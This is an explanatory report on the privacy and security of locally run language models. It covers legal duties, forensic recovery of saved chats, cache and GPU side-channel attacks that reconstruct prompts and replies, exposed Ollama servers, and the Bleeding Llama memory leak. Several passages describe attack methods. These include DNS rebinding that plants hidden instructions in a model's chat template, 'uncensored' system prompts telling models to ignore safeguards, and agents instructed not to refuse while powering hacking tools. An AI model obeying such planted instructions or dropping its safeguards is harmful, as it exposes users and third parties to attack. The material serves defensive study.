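The dispute then moved from keeping chats to handing them over. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing details that identified the users. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99 per cent of them were irrelevant. Wang thought that removing those details and applying the court's confidentiality rules gave enough protection, and Stein agreed in January 2026.

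Those measures reduce the risk. A handful of lawyers reading under a confidentiality order exposes users far less than publication would, and few of the 20 million conversations would interest the lawyers. But a conversation can still identify someone without naming them, and none of the users had a say in the disclosure.

Someone who had summarised the same letter with llama.cpp would have had no conversation in those logs. They would still have to hand over a saved copy if a court ordered it in a case of their own, and deleting it once they expected a lawsuit could get them into legal trouble. But the demand would come to them directly, so they would know about it and could contest it, whereas ChatGPT users' conversations were drawn into a lawsuit between other parties.

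### The duties of an organisation that runs its own model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to people who handle personal data for purely personal or household purposes, so a patient who uses a local model to summarise a letter from a hospital does not have to comply with it. The hospital must comply even if its staff use the same model on the same kind of laptop, because the regulation covers the use of personal data whether or not the data leaves the device.

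Under the GDPR, the hospital is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It needs a lawful basis for summarising letters, such as a public hospital's legal task of providing care, and it has to meet a further condition because health data get extra protection. It must also tell patients how it uses their data, keep the data secure and be able to prove that it has done so. If the use is likely to be high-risk, the hospital must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned.

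A hosted provider that handles the letters for the hospital is a processor. The law requires a contract between the two, and the provider must help with security and impact assessments and report any breach to the hospital without undue delay. LM Studio describes itself as a processor for requests to its cloud models. It is not a processor when the model runs on the hospital's laptop, because it never receives the letter. The hospital then has no supplier to check, but it loses the help of the supplier's security staff.

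The extra work includes handling requests from patients, who can ask for a copy of the data that the hospital holds about them and sometimes for its deletion. LM Studio tells users that it cannot answer such requests about local use because it has nothing to retrieve, so the hospital might have to search for saved chats on every laptop its doctors use. Running one model on a server inside the hospital would make the requests easier to answer and would give the hospital a single set of access logs. It would also let the hospital read what its staff had typed, which would protect patients' data better but leave doctors with less privacy.

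Barberá (2025), in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, sets out how to manage these risks. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, commissioned the guide, but it is not the board's official position. Barberá traces the flow of data separately for each way of supplying a model, because the legal roles change with the flow. An organisation following the guide then estimates how likely and how serious each risk is, chooses measures against it, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps monitoring once the system is in use. An organisation that runs a model locally has to do all of this monitoring itself, whereas a hosted provider would do some of it. Barberá intends the guide to support an impact assessment, not to replace one.

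The model file itself can cause problems. Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025), in *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a study for the Council of Europe, distinguish the risks in a model from those in the system around it. They describe a chatbot that wrongly presented a German journalist as guilty of crimes he had only reported on. His name had appeared near those crimes in so many articles that the model had learned to connect them. Keeping a model offline does not remove this association, because it is in the weights.

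The study applies Convention 108+, the updated version of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. Like the GDPR, it requires organisations to collect no more data than they need, use them only for the stated purpose, keep them secure and let people correct them. Barberá and Popa-Fabre doubt that organisations can fully honour some of these rights with language models, because it is hard to find and correct a single fact in a model's weights. They interviewed companies, auditors and regulators, and found patchy internal processes and few formal privacy assessments. A small clinic that installs its own model is unlikely to do better.

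The organisation may also have to consider how the developer trained the model. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board advised organisations that deploy a model to make an appropriate check that its developer did not use personal data unlawfully. This is hard when the model is a file from Hugging Face and its developer has published little about the training data.

American law divides responsibility in a similar way. The HIPAA health privacy rules cover hospitals, most doctors and health insurers, and their business associates, the companies that handle patient information for them. A hospital that sends letters to a hosted model needs a signed agreement in which the model's provider accepts its own legal duties. A company that only supplies software and never has access to patient information is not a business associate, so the hospital needs no such agreement with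 the developers of llama.cpp.

The hospital must still analyse the security risks, control who can open the records, log their use and train its staff. If someone steals a laptop with patient letters on it, the hospital generally has to notify the patients, though usually not if it had encrypted the disk properly. HIPAA does not cover the patient at home, and it does not usually cover the company behind a consumer chatbot, so medical confidentiality may not apply to a letter that a patient pastes into one.

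### Local models on clinical records

In September 2024 Wiest, Ferber and colleagues published *Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval*, which tested whether a local model could turn doctors' notes into data that researchers can count. They gave three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 the medical histories of 500 patients and asked each to identify liver cirrhosis and four other features, including ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. Three medical experts, who did not know the model's answers, determined the correct ones by reading the same histories. The largest version, with 70 billion weights, did best.

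| Feature | Found when present | Ruled out when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Liver cirrhosis | 100% | 96% |
| Ascites | 95% | 95% |
| Shortness of breath | 87% | 97% |
| Abdominal pain | 84% | 97% |
| Confusion | 76% | 94% |

The model was very good at finding a diagnosis that doctors tend to name outright. But it missed about a quarter of the patients with confusion, which doctors can describe in many different ways.

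False alarms matter too, especially for less common symptoms. Suppose 50 of 500 patients were confused. The model would find 38 of them and miss 12. It would also wrongly flag 27 of the other 450 (6 per cent), so about four in ten of its positive results would be wrong. A researcher looking for suitable patients could check each positive result by hand, but a doctor could not safely treat the output as part of the record.

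The privacy benefit is that no outside company receives the notes. Wiest and colleagues measured accuracy, not privacy, and their notes came from MIMIC-IV, a collection of American hospital records with names and other identifiers already removed. Researchers who use MIMIC-IV also agree not to share it with third parties, so a local model was an easy way to comply. The benefit would be greater for a hospital working with its own letters, which still contain names.

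Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. The 70-billion-parameter version would take up about 43 gigabytes in the Q4_K_M format, which suits a hospital workstation better than a doctor's laptop. Since the smaller versions did worse, a hospital that wants the privacy of a local model may have to buy better hardware to get acceptable accuracy.

### When the device checks its owner

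Patients and hospitals that use llama.cpp choose the model and decide what to ask it. An operating system's maker can also build in a model that inspects the device owner's files for a purpose the maker has set. This can affect the owner's privacy even if the files stay on the device, because the result of the inspection can leave it.

Apple announced such a system in August 2021 and planned to start with users in the United States. The system would detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. A neural network called NeuralHash would run on the iPhone and turn each photo into a short code that stayed the same if somebody resized or slightly altered the picture. The phone would compare this code with an encrypted database of codes for known abuse images, and the encryption would hide the result from the phone's owner. The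 phone would then attach an encrypted record of the comparison to the upload.

Apple could not open these records until an account had about 30 matches. Its staff would then look at the matching images and, if they confirmed the matches, close the account and report it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. It described the design as more private than the usual method, in which a provider scans every photo on its servers, because Apple would learn nothing about photos that did not match.

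More than 90 civil liberties groups asked Apple to drop the plan. Their main objection was that a government looking for a protest poster or a banned religious text would only have to get its code added to the database, because the phone had no way to identify what a code stood for. Fourteen security researchers, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Whitfield Diffie, developed the argument that October in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They accepted that scanning on the device reveals less than uploading everything, but argued that a small change in the software could extend the search to everything on the phone, whereas a search on a company's servers covers only what people have chosen to store there.

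Apple replied that it would refuse any such demand from a government. The database would contain only codes that at least two child safety organisations in different countries had supplied, which would prevent one government from adding its own codes. Apple would publish a digest of the database so that users could check that everyone had the same one. Anybody could avoid the scan by turning off iCloud Photos.

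These answers address mistakes better than government pressure. The digest could prove that every phone had the same list but not that the list contained only abuse images, and a company can refuse a government's request more easily than a law. Nobody had evidence in 2021 that a government had asked for such a change. But governments do press Apple for access to users' data. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from the United Kingdom after the British government had reportedly ordered it to provide a way to access encrypted data.

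The technology also had flaws. Within two weeks of the announcement, a programmer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from iPhone software, and others soon made unrelated images with identical codes. In theory, someone could have sent a victim harmless-looking pictures that counted as matches. Apple answered that the extracted version was not final, and that the human reviewers and a second check on its servers would catch such images. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

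Apple did release another scanner that it had announced on the same day. In children's accounts, a model on the phone checks pictures in Messages for nudity, blurs any it detects and shows a warning. Under the original plan, the phone would also have alerted the parents of a child under 13 who then viewed or sent such a picture. Critics pointed out that this could expose a gay teenager, or a child with an abusive parent. Apple removed the alert before releasing the feature in December 2021, so the phone still checks pictures but doesn't notify anyone else about them.

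## What other programs and investigators can recover from the machine

When a model runs locally, no provider receives a copy of the conversation, so the main record is whatever the user's computer has saved. The amount saved depends largely on which program the user typed into.

### What each program saves

In tests published in March 2026, Murtuza examined Ollama 0.11.8, LM Studio 0.3.24 and an August 2025 build of llama.cpp on both Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux. Copies of the whole disk from before and after installation showed which files each program had added. Murtuza then entered ten prompts, some containing made-up keywords that would be easy to search for, shut the machine down and looked for the conversation on the disk.

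| Program and how the user typed | Prompts found | Replies found | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Studio, chat window | All | All | One file for each conversation |
| Ollama, in a terminal | All | None | A plain-text history file |
| llama.cpp, prompt included in the command | All | None | The terminal's own list of past commands |
| llama.cpp, interactive chat in a terminal | None | None | Nowhere on the disk |

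LM Studio's files also record the time, the model and its settings, and each file's name includes the time the conversation began, to the millisecond. Anyone who can open the files can read them in a text editor. If the user adds the consultant's letter to a chat, LM Studio may keep both the original file and the text it extracted, and the original can remain after the user deletes the chat. LM Studio also keeps a separate history of requests that other programs send to its local server. These requests never appear in the chat window.

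Ollama's history file contains only what the user typed in the terminal, not prompts from other programs. Its server log records the times of requests and may include their full text if the user has turned on detailed logging.

Ollama and llama.cpp can leave more data on the machine than these tests suggest. Ollama's desktop app keeps its chats in a database, and one developer has published a set of scripts for clearing it, *Ollama Chat History Cleaner*. llama.cpp includes a browser-based chat page that saves every message in the browser's storage. Separate chat programs add their own copies. For example, AnythingLLM's *General information* lists a folder that holds the text of every document the user has uploaded.

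While a model is running, the prompt and reply are also in the computer's working memory. Murtuza copied this memory during the chats and says it may be the only source for an interactive llama.cpp session, but doesn't say how much text it yielded. The contents disappear when the machine shuts down, except for any parts the operating system has moved to disk to free up memory.

### What encryption, passwords and deletion prevent

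Murtuza assumed that the owner had not encrypted the disk. Encryption would prevent a thief, or an investigator with a switched-off laptop, from reading the saved chats without the password or a recovery key. Employers often hold the recovery keys for the laptops they issue. Encryption does not protect the chats from malware, because once the owner has signed in, the operating system decrypts files for any program that has permission to open them.

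An account password stops other ordinary users on the computer from opening the owner's files, though an administrator can usually get past it. The password does not stop someone from removing an unencrypted disk and reading it on another machine. If an encrypted laptop is on but locked, the encryption key and recent conversations may still be in memory, and specialists can sometimes copy them.

Deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, and the text remains until something overwrites it. Murtuza expects deleted LM Studio conversations to be highly recoverable because their regular structure makes them easy to recognise. Recovery is less certain on solid-state drives, which often clear freed space automatically. A deleted message can also remain in an unused part of a database file. The scripts for clearing Ollama's chats give users the option to back them up first, which keeps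 a copy of the chats.

### When the records are evidence

The same files can help a lawful investigation. Murtuza gives the examples of an employee who uses a local model to process trade secrets and then smuggles them out of the company, and a criminal who uses one to write phishing emails. In either case, investigators need the device itself.

Even without a saved chat, investigators may be able to show that someone used a model. Every GGUF file starts with the same four letters, so a search of the whole disk can find a model that the owner has renamed or hidden in an unusual folder. Windows also keeps records of which programs have run. Murtuza suggests that a suspect's choice of llama.cpp over LM Studio may indicate technical skill and an awareness of forensics. The choice is weak evidence of forensic awareness, because plenty of people choose llama.cpp for its speed or because other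 software depends on it.

A saved conversation shows that somebody used the account, but not who was at the keyboard, and it is a text file that is easy to alter. Murtuza recommends that the makers of these programs offer organisations an optional log in which each entry depends cryptographically on the one before, so that later changes can be detected. A hospital could use such a log to check which letters a doctor had summarised, but it would also create a fuller record of everything the doctor typed.

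Investigators may find a lot that is unrelated to the case, since people ask models about their health, money and relationships. Murtuza argues that they should keep strictly to what the warrant allows. This is especially important for local models, because one folder can contain years of conversations when no provider's retention limit applies.

### When malware would need a side channel

Malware rarely needs forensic methods to recover chats, because a program running in the owner's account on an ordinary Windows or Linux laptop can usually open LM Studio's conversation files. It can read the exact text, including old chats, and may also be able to record the screen and keyboard.

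A side channel, an unintended signal such as timing that reveals what a program is processing, is useful to an attacker who cannot read the conversation from a saved file. The user may not have saved it, or the malicious program may be in another user's account or in a sandbox, which restricts the files it can open. Phones put every app in a sandbox. The attacks described here all need a program on the same machine, unlike flaws that let someone read a server's memory over a network.

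### How a processor cache reveals words

A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor that holds copies of recently used data. Reading from main memory takes much longer, and a program can measure the difference by timing its own reads.

Many Intel processors can run two programs on one core at the same time, a feature called Hyper-Threading. Both programs then share the core's smallest and fastest cache. Neither can read the other's data, but an attacker's program can fill the cache with its own data, wait, and time how long that data takes to read back. A slow read means the other program has pushed some of the attacker's data out of that part of the cache, which reveals roughly which memory address the other program used.

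This matters for language models because of the last step in producing each word, when the runtime looks up a token's number in the vocabulary to get its text. The entries are in a table, so the token's number determines the address. The cache has 64 parts, called sets, and the address determines which set the lookup uses. If the table starts at the beginning of a memory page, which is normally 4,096 bytes long, then

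set = ⌊(*r* × *E* mod 4096) ÷ 64⌋

where *r* is the token's number, *E* is the size of an entry in bytes, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose each entry takes 40 bytes. Token 1,000 is then 40,000 bytes into the table. Dividing by 4,096 leaves a remainder of 3,136, which puts the token in set 49. Token 2,000 leaves a remainder of 2,176, which puts it in set 34, so an attacker could tell the two apart.

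With only 64 sets, though, each one corresponds to about 500 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000, or 2,000 in a vocabulary of 128,000. An observer therefore learns little from a single measurement about which word the model wrote, but can learn more from a long series, because most combinations of the possible words would not make sense. If the reply so far is "take one tablet twice", "daily" is much more likely than the other tokens in its set.

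### Reconstructing the reply

In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) turned this principle into a working attack. Their program needs no special privileges, but it has to run on the same physical core as the runtime. It first sends its own requests to the local server. Because it can read the replies, it can record the cache pattern that goes with each token. It sorts these patterns into 64 groups, and the researchers train a language model to translate sequences of group numbers into text. After that, the program only has to monitor the cache while the local model answers someone else's requests.

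They tested the attack on a laptop (Intel Core i7-8650U) and a desktop (Intel Core i7-11700K), using both llama.cpp and Hugging Face's Transformers library. The replies came from three public collections covering general conversation, medical questions and programming. Another language model compared each reconstruction with the original and decided whether the attack had succeeded. The table gives the success rates for llama.cpp on the desktop.

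| Collection | Model | First 32 tokens | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (general) | Phi-3-mini | 62% | 87% |
| UltraChat (general) | Llama-3 | 45% | 75% |
| ChatDoctor (medical) | Phi-3-mini | 64% | 91% |
| ChatDoctor (medical) | Llama-3 | 52% | 81% |
| Code-Alpaca (programming) | Phi-3-mini | 88% | 91% |
| Code-Alpaca (programming) | Llama-3 | 82% | 87% |

Llama-3 is harder to spy on because its vocabulary is four times as large, so more tokens share each set.

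These rates make the attack look more accurate than it is. Weiss and colleagues describe a success as a reconstruction with the same meaning as the original, but their instructions let the judge accept one that shared only its topic or structure, even if it was "partial or noisy". One reconstruction counted as a success replaced "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" with "Cyanobacteria and fungi", getting wrong the detail a snooper would want to know. With Phi-3-mini on the desktop, the attack reproduced 18 per cent of the UltraChat openings exactly, but only 0.5 per cent of the whole replies. The medical replies may also be easier to reconstruct because many seem to share stock phrases.

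The reconstructions, however, depend on information from the cache and are not just plausible guesses. When the researchers put every token in the same group, so that the cache gave no information about the words, the success rate fell almost to zero.

Most of the tests also took place in favourable conditions. The researchers measured the cache pattern of each token separately and combined the measurements to match existing replies. For a realistic test, they attacked OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, while it answered prompts using Phi-3-mini. The success rate for the first 32 tokens was 30 per cent, about half the rate in the controlled test. On a newer Intel processor, the Core i9-13950HX, controlled tests succeeded 38 per cent of the time with Phi-3-mini and 32 per cent with Llama-3.

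The attacker also has to learn the patterns without being noticed. Learning them took 250 specially written requests over about six minutes, or 7,650 ordinary ones over about three hours, and LM Studio would record all of these in its request history. The patterns change whenever the runtime restarts, because the table moves in memory. An agent that runs all week is therefore a much better target than someone who opens a model to summarise one letter and then closes it.

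Turning off Hyper-Threading blocks this attack, but Weiss and colleagues put the loss of performance at 25 to 35 per cent. They also suggest shuffling the table while the runtime is in use or restarting the runtime regularly, either of which would force the attacker to learn the patterns again. Requiring an API key for the local server might hinder the attack with less disruption, because the attacker needs to send requests and see the replies, but the researchers did not test this. They tested only Intel processors, and Apple's own chips do not let two programs share a core in this way.

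### An attack that also recovers the prompt

Weiss and colleagues' attack recovers only the reply, which for the hospital letter would be the summary. The attack in *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, May 2025) also recovers the prompt. It observes an earlier step, in which the runtime looks up the vector for each token. Every token of the prompt goes through this step, and so does almost every token of the reply, because the runtime feeds reply tokens back into the model.

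The spying program opens the same model file as the runtime. If the runtime maps the file into memory, the operating system keeps a single copy for both programs. The spying program can then check whether a particular row of the vector table is in the cache, which identifies an individual token instead of a group of 500 or more.

| | 2026 attack | 2025 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Text recovered | Reply | Prompt and reply |
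| Must share a processor core with the runtime | Yes | No |
| Must send its own requests to the model | Yes | No |
| Must open the model file | No | Usually |

Gao and colleagues tested five models with llama.cpp. On average, the recovered replies were 94.8 per cent similar to the originals, character by character, and the recovered prompts 82.7 per cent. Prompts are harder to recover because the runtime processes their tokens in batches, which mixes up the order. The researchers trained a language model to restore the order, using the recovered reply as a guide. This worked well for short questions, but for prompts of about 200 tokens the similarity was only about a third. A thousand-token hospital letter would probably be badly scrambled, although even a jumbled list of its words could reveal the diagnosis and the drugs.

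Gao and colleagues also report that the recovered prompts were 98 per cent similar to the originals in meaning, but guessing can score nearly as high on this measure. In a separate comparison, the full attack scored 96.9 per cent, and a language model that guessed the prompt from the reply alone scored 91.5 per cent. The character-by-character scores in that comparison, 76 and 55 per cent, better indicate how much the cache added.

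The two teams differ on whether a graphics card prevents this leak. Weiss and colleagues say it disappears when the whole model fits on the card. But Gao and colleagues still exploited it in nine of the ten programs they tested with a graphics card and default settings, including Ollama and LM Studio. Those nine ran the vector lookup on the ordinary processor even when the card did everything else. The exception, Hugging Face's Transformers library, ran it on the card. Gao and colleagues' direct tests seem the better evidence, at least for the versions they used.

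For many people, this attack adds little to what malware can already do. LM Studio keeps its models and conversations under the same folder, so a program that can open the model file can usually open the chats too. The attack is more useful against an interactive llama.cpp session, which leaves no saved chat. It could also matter on a shared Linux computer. Murtuza found that Ollama may store models there in a place every account can reach, so another user could open the model file but not the owner's history.

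A runtime can prevent the usual form of the attack by loading the model without mapping the file. In Gao and colleagues' tests, this made llama.cpp take 17 per cent longer to load a model and use nearly 32 per cent more memory when running two or more copies at once. They prefer a system that lets only approved programs share the model's memory, but none of the runtimes they examined had one.

### Leftover data on graphics chips

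An older flaw let one program read data another had left in a graphics processor. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) explains that some chips did not clear a small working memory before the next program used it. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, one query to a 7-billion-weight model in llama.cpp leaked about 181 megabytes.

Most of the leaked data was fragments of the weights and intermediate results. The weight fragments were enough to identify an open-weight model, which an attacker could then download. After that, the attacker needed only the input to the model's final layer, about 4 kilobytes per token, to repeat the last calculation and work out the word. The researchers recovered a chat reply this way with only a few wrong, missing or repeated words. To simplify the demonstration, they had replaced one of llama.cpp's routines with a version that left the whole input in the leaky memory,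 but they say a more complicated method would have worked without this change.

The researchers tested 11 devices and found the leak on chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google confirmed it on some chips from Imagination, a British designer. NVIDIA and Arm said their products were not affected, and the researchers found no leak on the Intel hardware they tested. A web page could not exploit the flaw, because browsers add checks to code that runs on the graphics processor.

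LeftoverLocals had a clearer advantage over ordinary malware than either cache attack did, particularly on phones. A phone's sandbox stops one app from opening another's files, but both apps use the same graphics chip, so a malicious app could have obtained text that the sandbox was supposed to protect.

By January 2024, the makers had fixed only some of the affected devices. Apple confirmed that month that its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked data. Qualcomm had released new firmware for some devices, and Imagination had sent its customers a fix in December 2023. AMD was still working on a fix.

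AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes an operating mode that stops programs from using the graphics processor at the same time and clears some of its memory between them. AMD began releasing the mode in driver updates in May 2024. SecurityWeek had reported beforehand that AMD would not turn it on by default. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, a bulletin about a related leak, describes what appears to be the same mode. An administrator has to enable it, and it can slow the computer when several programs need the graphics processor. An affected card may therefore still leak if nobody has changed the setting.

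## Local servers reachable from the internet

The attacks on caches and graphics chips require a malicious program on the user's machine, but an attacker doesn't need one if a local server accepts requests from the internet and has no password.

### How a private server becomes public

Like llama.cpp's server, Ollama by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, at 127.0.0.1 on port 11434. People often have good reasons to change this. For example, a hospital that buys one powerful computer to summarise letters will want doctors to use it from their own laptops. An administrator can allow this by setting `OLLAMA_HOST` to `0.0.0.0`, which makes Ollama accept connections on every IPv4 address the computer has. Ollama's local interface requires no password before or after the change, so anyone who can reach the port can list the models, use them and add new ones.

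The network determines whether a server set to accept connections from anyone can be reached from the whole internet. A home router or hospital firewall normally blocks incoming connections unless somebody makes an exception. A rented server often has a public address and no separate firewall, so that setting alone may expose it to the internet.

Docker, which runs programs in isolated packages called containers, makes the mistake easier. Ollama's example Docker command publishes port 11434, and Docker makes published ports available to other machines unless the user specifies otherwise. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) points out that a rule in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, doesn't help because Docker routes the traffic around it. An administrator may therefore believe the port is closed when it is open.

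Sources disagree about which network addresses Ollama listens on by default. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a security company's report on a serious flaw in Ollama, says the program listens on all network interfaces when it starts. Ollama's documentation and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, a notice about the same flaw, give the default as 127.0.0.1, which is reachable only from the same computer. Cyera may have been describing the Docker version. With its default settings, the desktop app does not accept connections from other computers.

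A server can also be exposed through a tunnel, a service that relays requests from a public web address to a port on the user's machine. Ollama's documentation explains how to set one up with ngrok or Cloudflare, but the example commands don't add a password. Ollama still listens only at 127.0.0.1 when a tunnel is used, so checking the listening address would not reveal the exposure.

A web page can sometimes reach a server that isn't on the internet. In August 2026 the firm Oasis Security disclosed such a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents. On Windows, NemoClaw could leave Ollama listening beyond 127.0.0.1, and Cross (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack*, explains that this defeated Ollama's check on which websites may send it requests. In the attack, called DNS rebinding, a malicious page's domain name points first to the attacker's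 server and then, once the page has loaded, to the victim's machine. The browser treats the two as the same site and lets the page send requests to Ollama.

The page could then add hidden instructions to the model's chat template, and they would apply to every later conversation. NVIDIA has patched the flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

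### How many servers are open

In January 2026, SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) and Censys, which scans the internet, published *Silent Brothers*, the largest study of open Ollama servers. Over 293 days, they found Ollama at 175,108 addresses in 130 countries.

That total is a poor guide to how many servers were open at any one time. More than a third of the addresses appeared only once. Many home connections change their internet address occasionally, so one computer may have been counted several times. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts, 13 per cent of the total, accounted for 76 per cent of the observations.

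*Ollama Drama* (2025), published by Censys a few months earlier, reported a much lower figure of 21,100 hosts on a single day in September. More than half were in one of Amazon's networks, and most hosts there seemed to offer at least 49 services, which is very unusual for a real server. No host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, had more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon hosts were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. It removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

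Censys then sent two harmless questions to the models on those hosts, and about 1,500 hosts answered at least one. Others may have been too slow to reply, so this is a minimum for the number that strangers could use. SentinelLABS does not describe removing honeypots, so its 175,108 hosts may include some too.

The most recent count comes from the security firm Rapid7, whose results KIberblick reports. The table compares it with the others.

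| Source | Period | What it counted | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | Every address seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | All hosts | 21,100 |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | Hosts left after removing likely decoys | 10,600 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Estimate, with no method given | About 300,000 |

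Rapid7 and Censys scan in different ways, so Rapid7's lower figure isn't evidence that the problem is shrinking. Censys found that the number of open servers running AI software of all kinds rose by 63 per cent between October 2025 and July 2026, to 267,915.

Cyera's estimate is hard to reconcile with that total. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical*, reports that 113,926 of the servers ran n8n, a program for automating office work. That was more than twice as many as ran the next product, the agent OpenClaw. Ollama ranked below OpenClaw, so Censys must have found fewer than 57,000 Ollama servers in July. The number open at any one time is probably in the tens of thousands at most.

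### What a scan can and cannot show

Anyone who can connect to an Ollama server can look up which models it has and what they can do. SentinelLABS found the Q4_K_M format on 48 per cent of hosts, and models that support tool calling on slightly more than 48 per cent. At least 201 hosts had a standard "uncensored" system prompt, an instruction stored with the model to ignore its safeguards.

That is about one host in 900. The true figure must be higher, because the researchers could count only prompts that the servers revealed and would have missed models retrained not to refuse.

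SentinelLABS considers tool calling on open servers the most serious risk it found, because such a server can "execute privileged operations". The 48 per cent figure is weak evidence for this, because it is based on Ollama's label, which means only that a model can write tool requests. A stranger who queries the server directly gets such a request back as text, and nothing happens to the owner's files. The scan cannot detect whether the owner has connected an agent to the model, or whether strangers can reach that agent.

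SentinelLABS also warns that many servers use the Q4_K_M format, so one flaw in handling it could affect them all at once. The shared runtime seems a bigger concern, since a fault in Ollama can affect a server whatever format its models use.

A scan cannot always identify a server's owner. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 per cent of hosts, depending on the method. It found that 32 per cent of hosts were on home and telecom networks by one classification and 56 per cent by another.

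### What strangers do with an open server

The simplest abuse is to use the model while the owner pays for the electricity. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated Ollama and two similar products. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. In four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, but only about 6 per cent of the addresses asked a model to write anything. Most requests just checked which models and versions were there.

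Some visitors wanted to use the models to attack other people. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoys to power hacking tools. Two were programs that automatically search for security weaknesses, and the third was a coding agent with instructions meant to stop the model from refusing. If the servers had been real, anyone investigating the attacks might have been led first to the servers' owners.

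Strangers can also spend the owner's money if the server is signed in to an Ollama account, because anyone who can reach the server can use that account to run models in Ollama's cloud. In Rapid7's scan, 79 per cent of the open servers listed at least one cloud model. Rapid7 did not send prompts to the models, so it doesn't know how many servers were signed in.

Rapid7's best evidence of intrusion comes from the servers' model lists, which show any model a stranger adds. Rapid7 found signs of such additions on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 55 per cent. On 1,817 servers, someone had loaded a model from a bare IP address, which shows whoever controls that address that the server carries out commands and can connect to the outside. Many of the other signs were only markers, so most of these servers may have suffered no further harm.

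On 55 servers, model names contained encoded paths to sensitive files, such as lists of passwords. This resembles an attack on a flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34. Rapid7 could not tell which versions the servers were running or whether the attackers got the files.

While the software works correctly, private documents are at less risk than these figures might suggest, because Ollama has no command that lets one user read another's conversations. A stranger could use the hospital's model but could not ask it for yesterday's letters. The risk is greater if the hospital has also exposed a program that searches its records. SentinelLABS notes that an intruder could then ask for a summary of an internal document. About 28 per cent of the servers in Rapid7's scan had embedding models, which such programs use to find related passages. Rapid7 suspects that many of these servers were connected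 to internal documents, but the lists of models are not enough to confirm this.

### Bleeding Llama

In early 2026 Cyera found a flaw that removed this protection. Ollama can build a new model from an uploaded file and quantize the weights as it does so. Before version 0.17.1, Ollama did not check that a GGUF file contained as much data as its index specified.

An attacker could therefore upload a tiny file labelled as holding a million numbers. Ollama would read past the end of the data and copy whatever came next in its own memory into the new model. The attacker could then use Ollama's feature for publishing models to send the result to a server of their choice, and no step required a password.

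The copied memory could include other users' prompts, system prompts and API keys. On a hospital's shared server, it could include patients' letters. In Cyera's demonstration, the attacker recovered text from the prompts of three people who were using a model from their own machines. If a coding agent was using the server, the memory could also hold the contents of files the agent had read.

Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on 2 February 2026. According to Hartmann (2026), in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week*, Ollama released the fix in version 0.17.1 on 24 February, but the release notes listed new features and did not mention security. Two days later, Cyera warned Ollama that users would not know the update was urgent.

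Ollama left it to Cyera to get the flaw a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue that many security scanners rely on. Cyera applied on 2 March to MITRE, the organisation that runs the catalogue. It was still waiting in late April, so it asked another company authorised to issue numbers, which assigned CVE-2026-7482 on 28 April. Cyera published the details on 2 May. For about two months, attackers could study the fix in Ollama's public code, while scanners that rely on CVE numbers could not warn administrators about the flaw.

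Nobody has shown that criminals used the flaw. The catalogue entry, CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), includes an assessment in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA found no exploitation. CISA made the assessment on 4 May, two days after Cyera published its report, so it does not cover any later attacks. Fewer servers must have been at risk than were open to the internet, because some owners had already updated theirs.

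### A second report of what may be the same flaw

The catalogue also contains CVE-2026-5757, which looks very similar. Jeremy Brown found it with the help of AI and reported it to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes the same missing check on the size of the data and the same way of sending the memory out. CERT/CC notified Ollama on 9 February, a week after Cyera did, and got no answer. On 22 April it announced that no patch was available, although version 0.17.1 had been out for eight weeks.

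The update for Bleeding Llama adds the check that CERT/CC recommended, so it probably fixes both flaws. But CERT/CC also mentions writing to memory, which Cyera does not. In May, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) noted that nobody had publicly established whether the update covers the second entry. In November, OffSeq (2026) still listed no fixed version and had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. An administrator running a current version is probably safe from both flaws, but can't confirm it from the catalogue.

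### Other flaws in Ollama and llama.cpp

Keeping the port closed would have stopped Bleeding Llama, but not two flaws in the Windows version of Ollama that became public at about the same time. Unlike the Mac version, Ollama for Windows did not check that a downloaded update came from Ollama. It also let the update server influence where the file was saved. An attacker who controlled the server's response could place a program in a folder whose contents Windows runs at every login.

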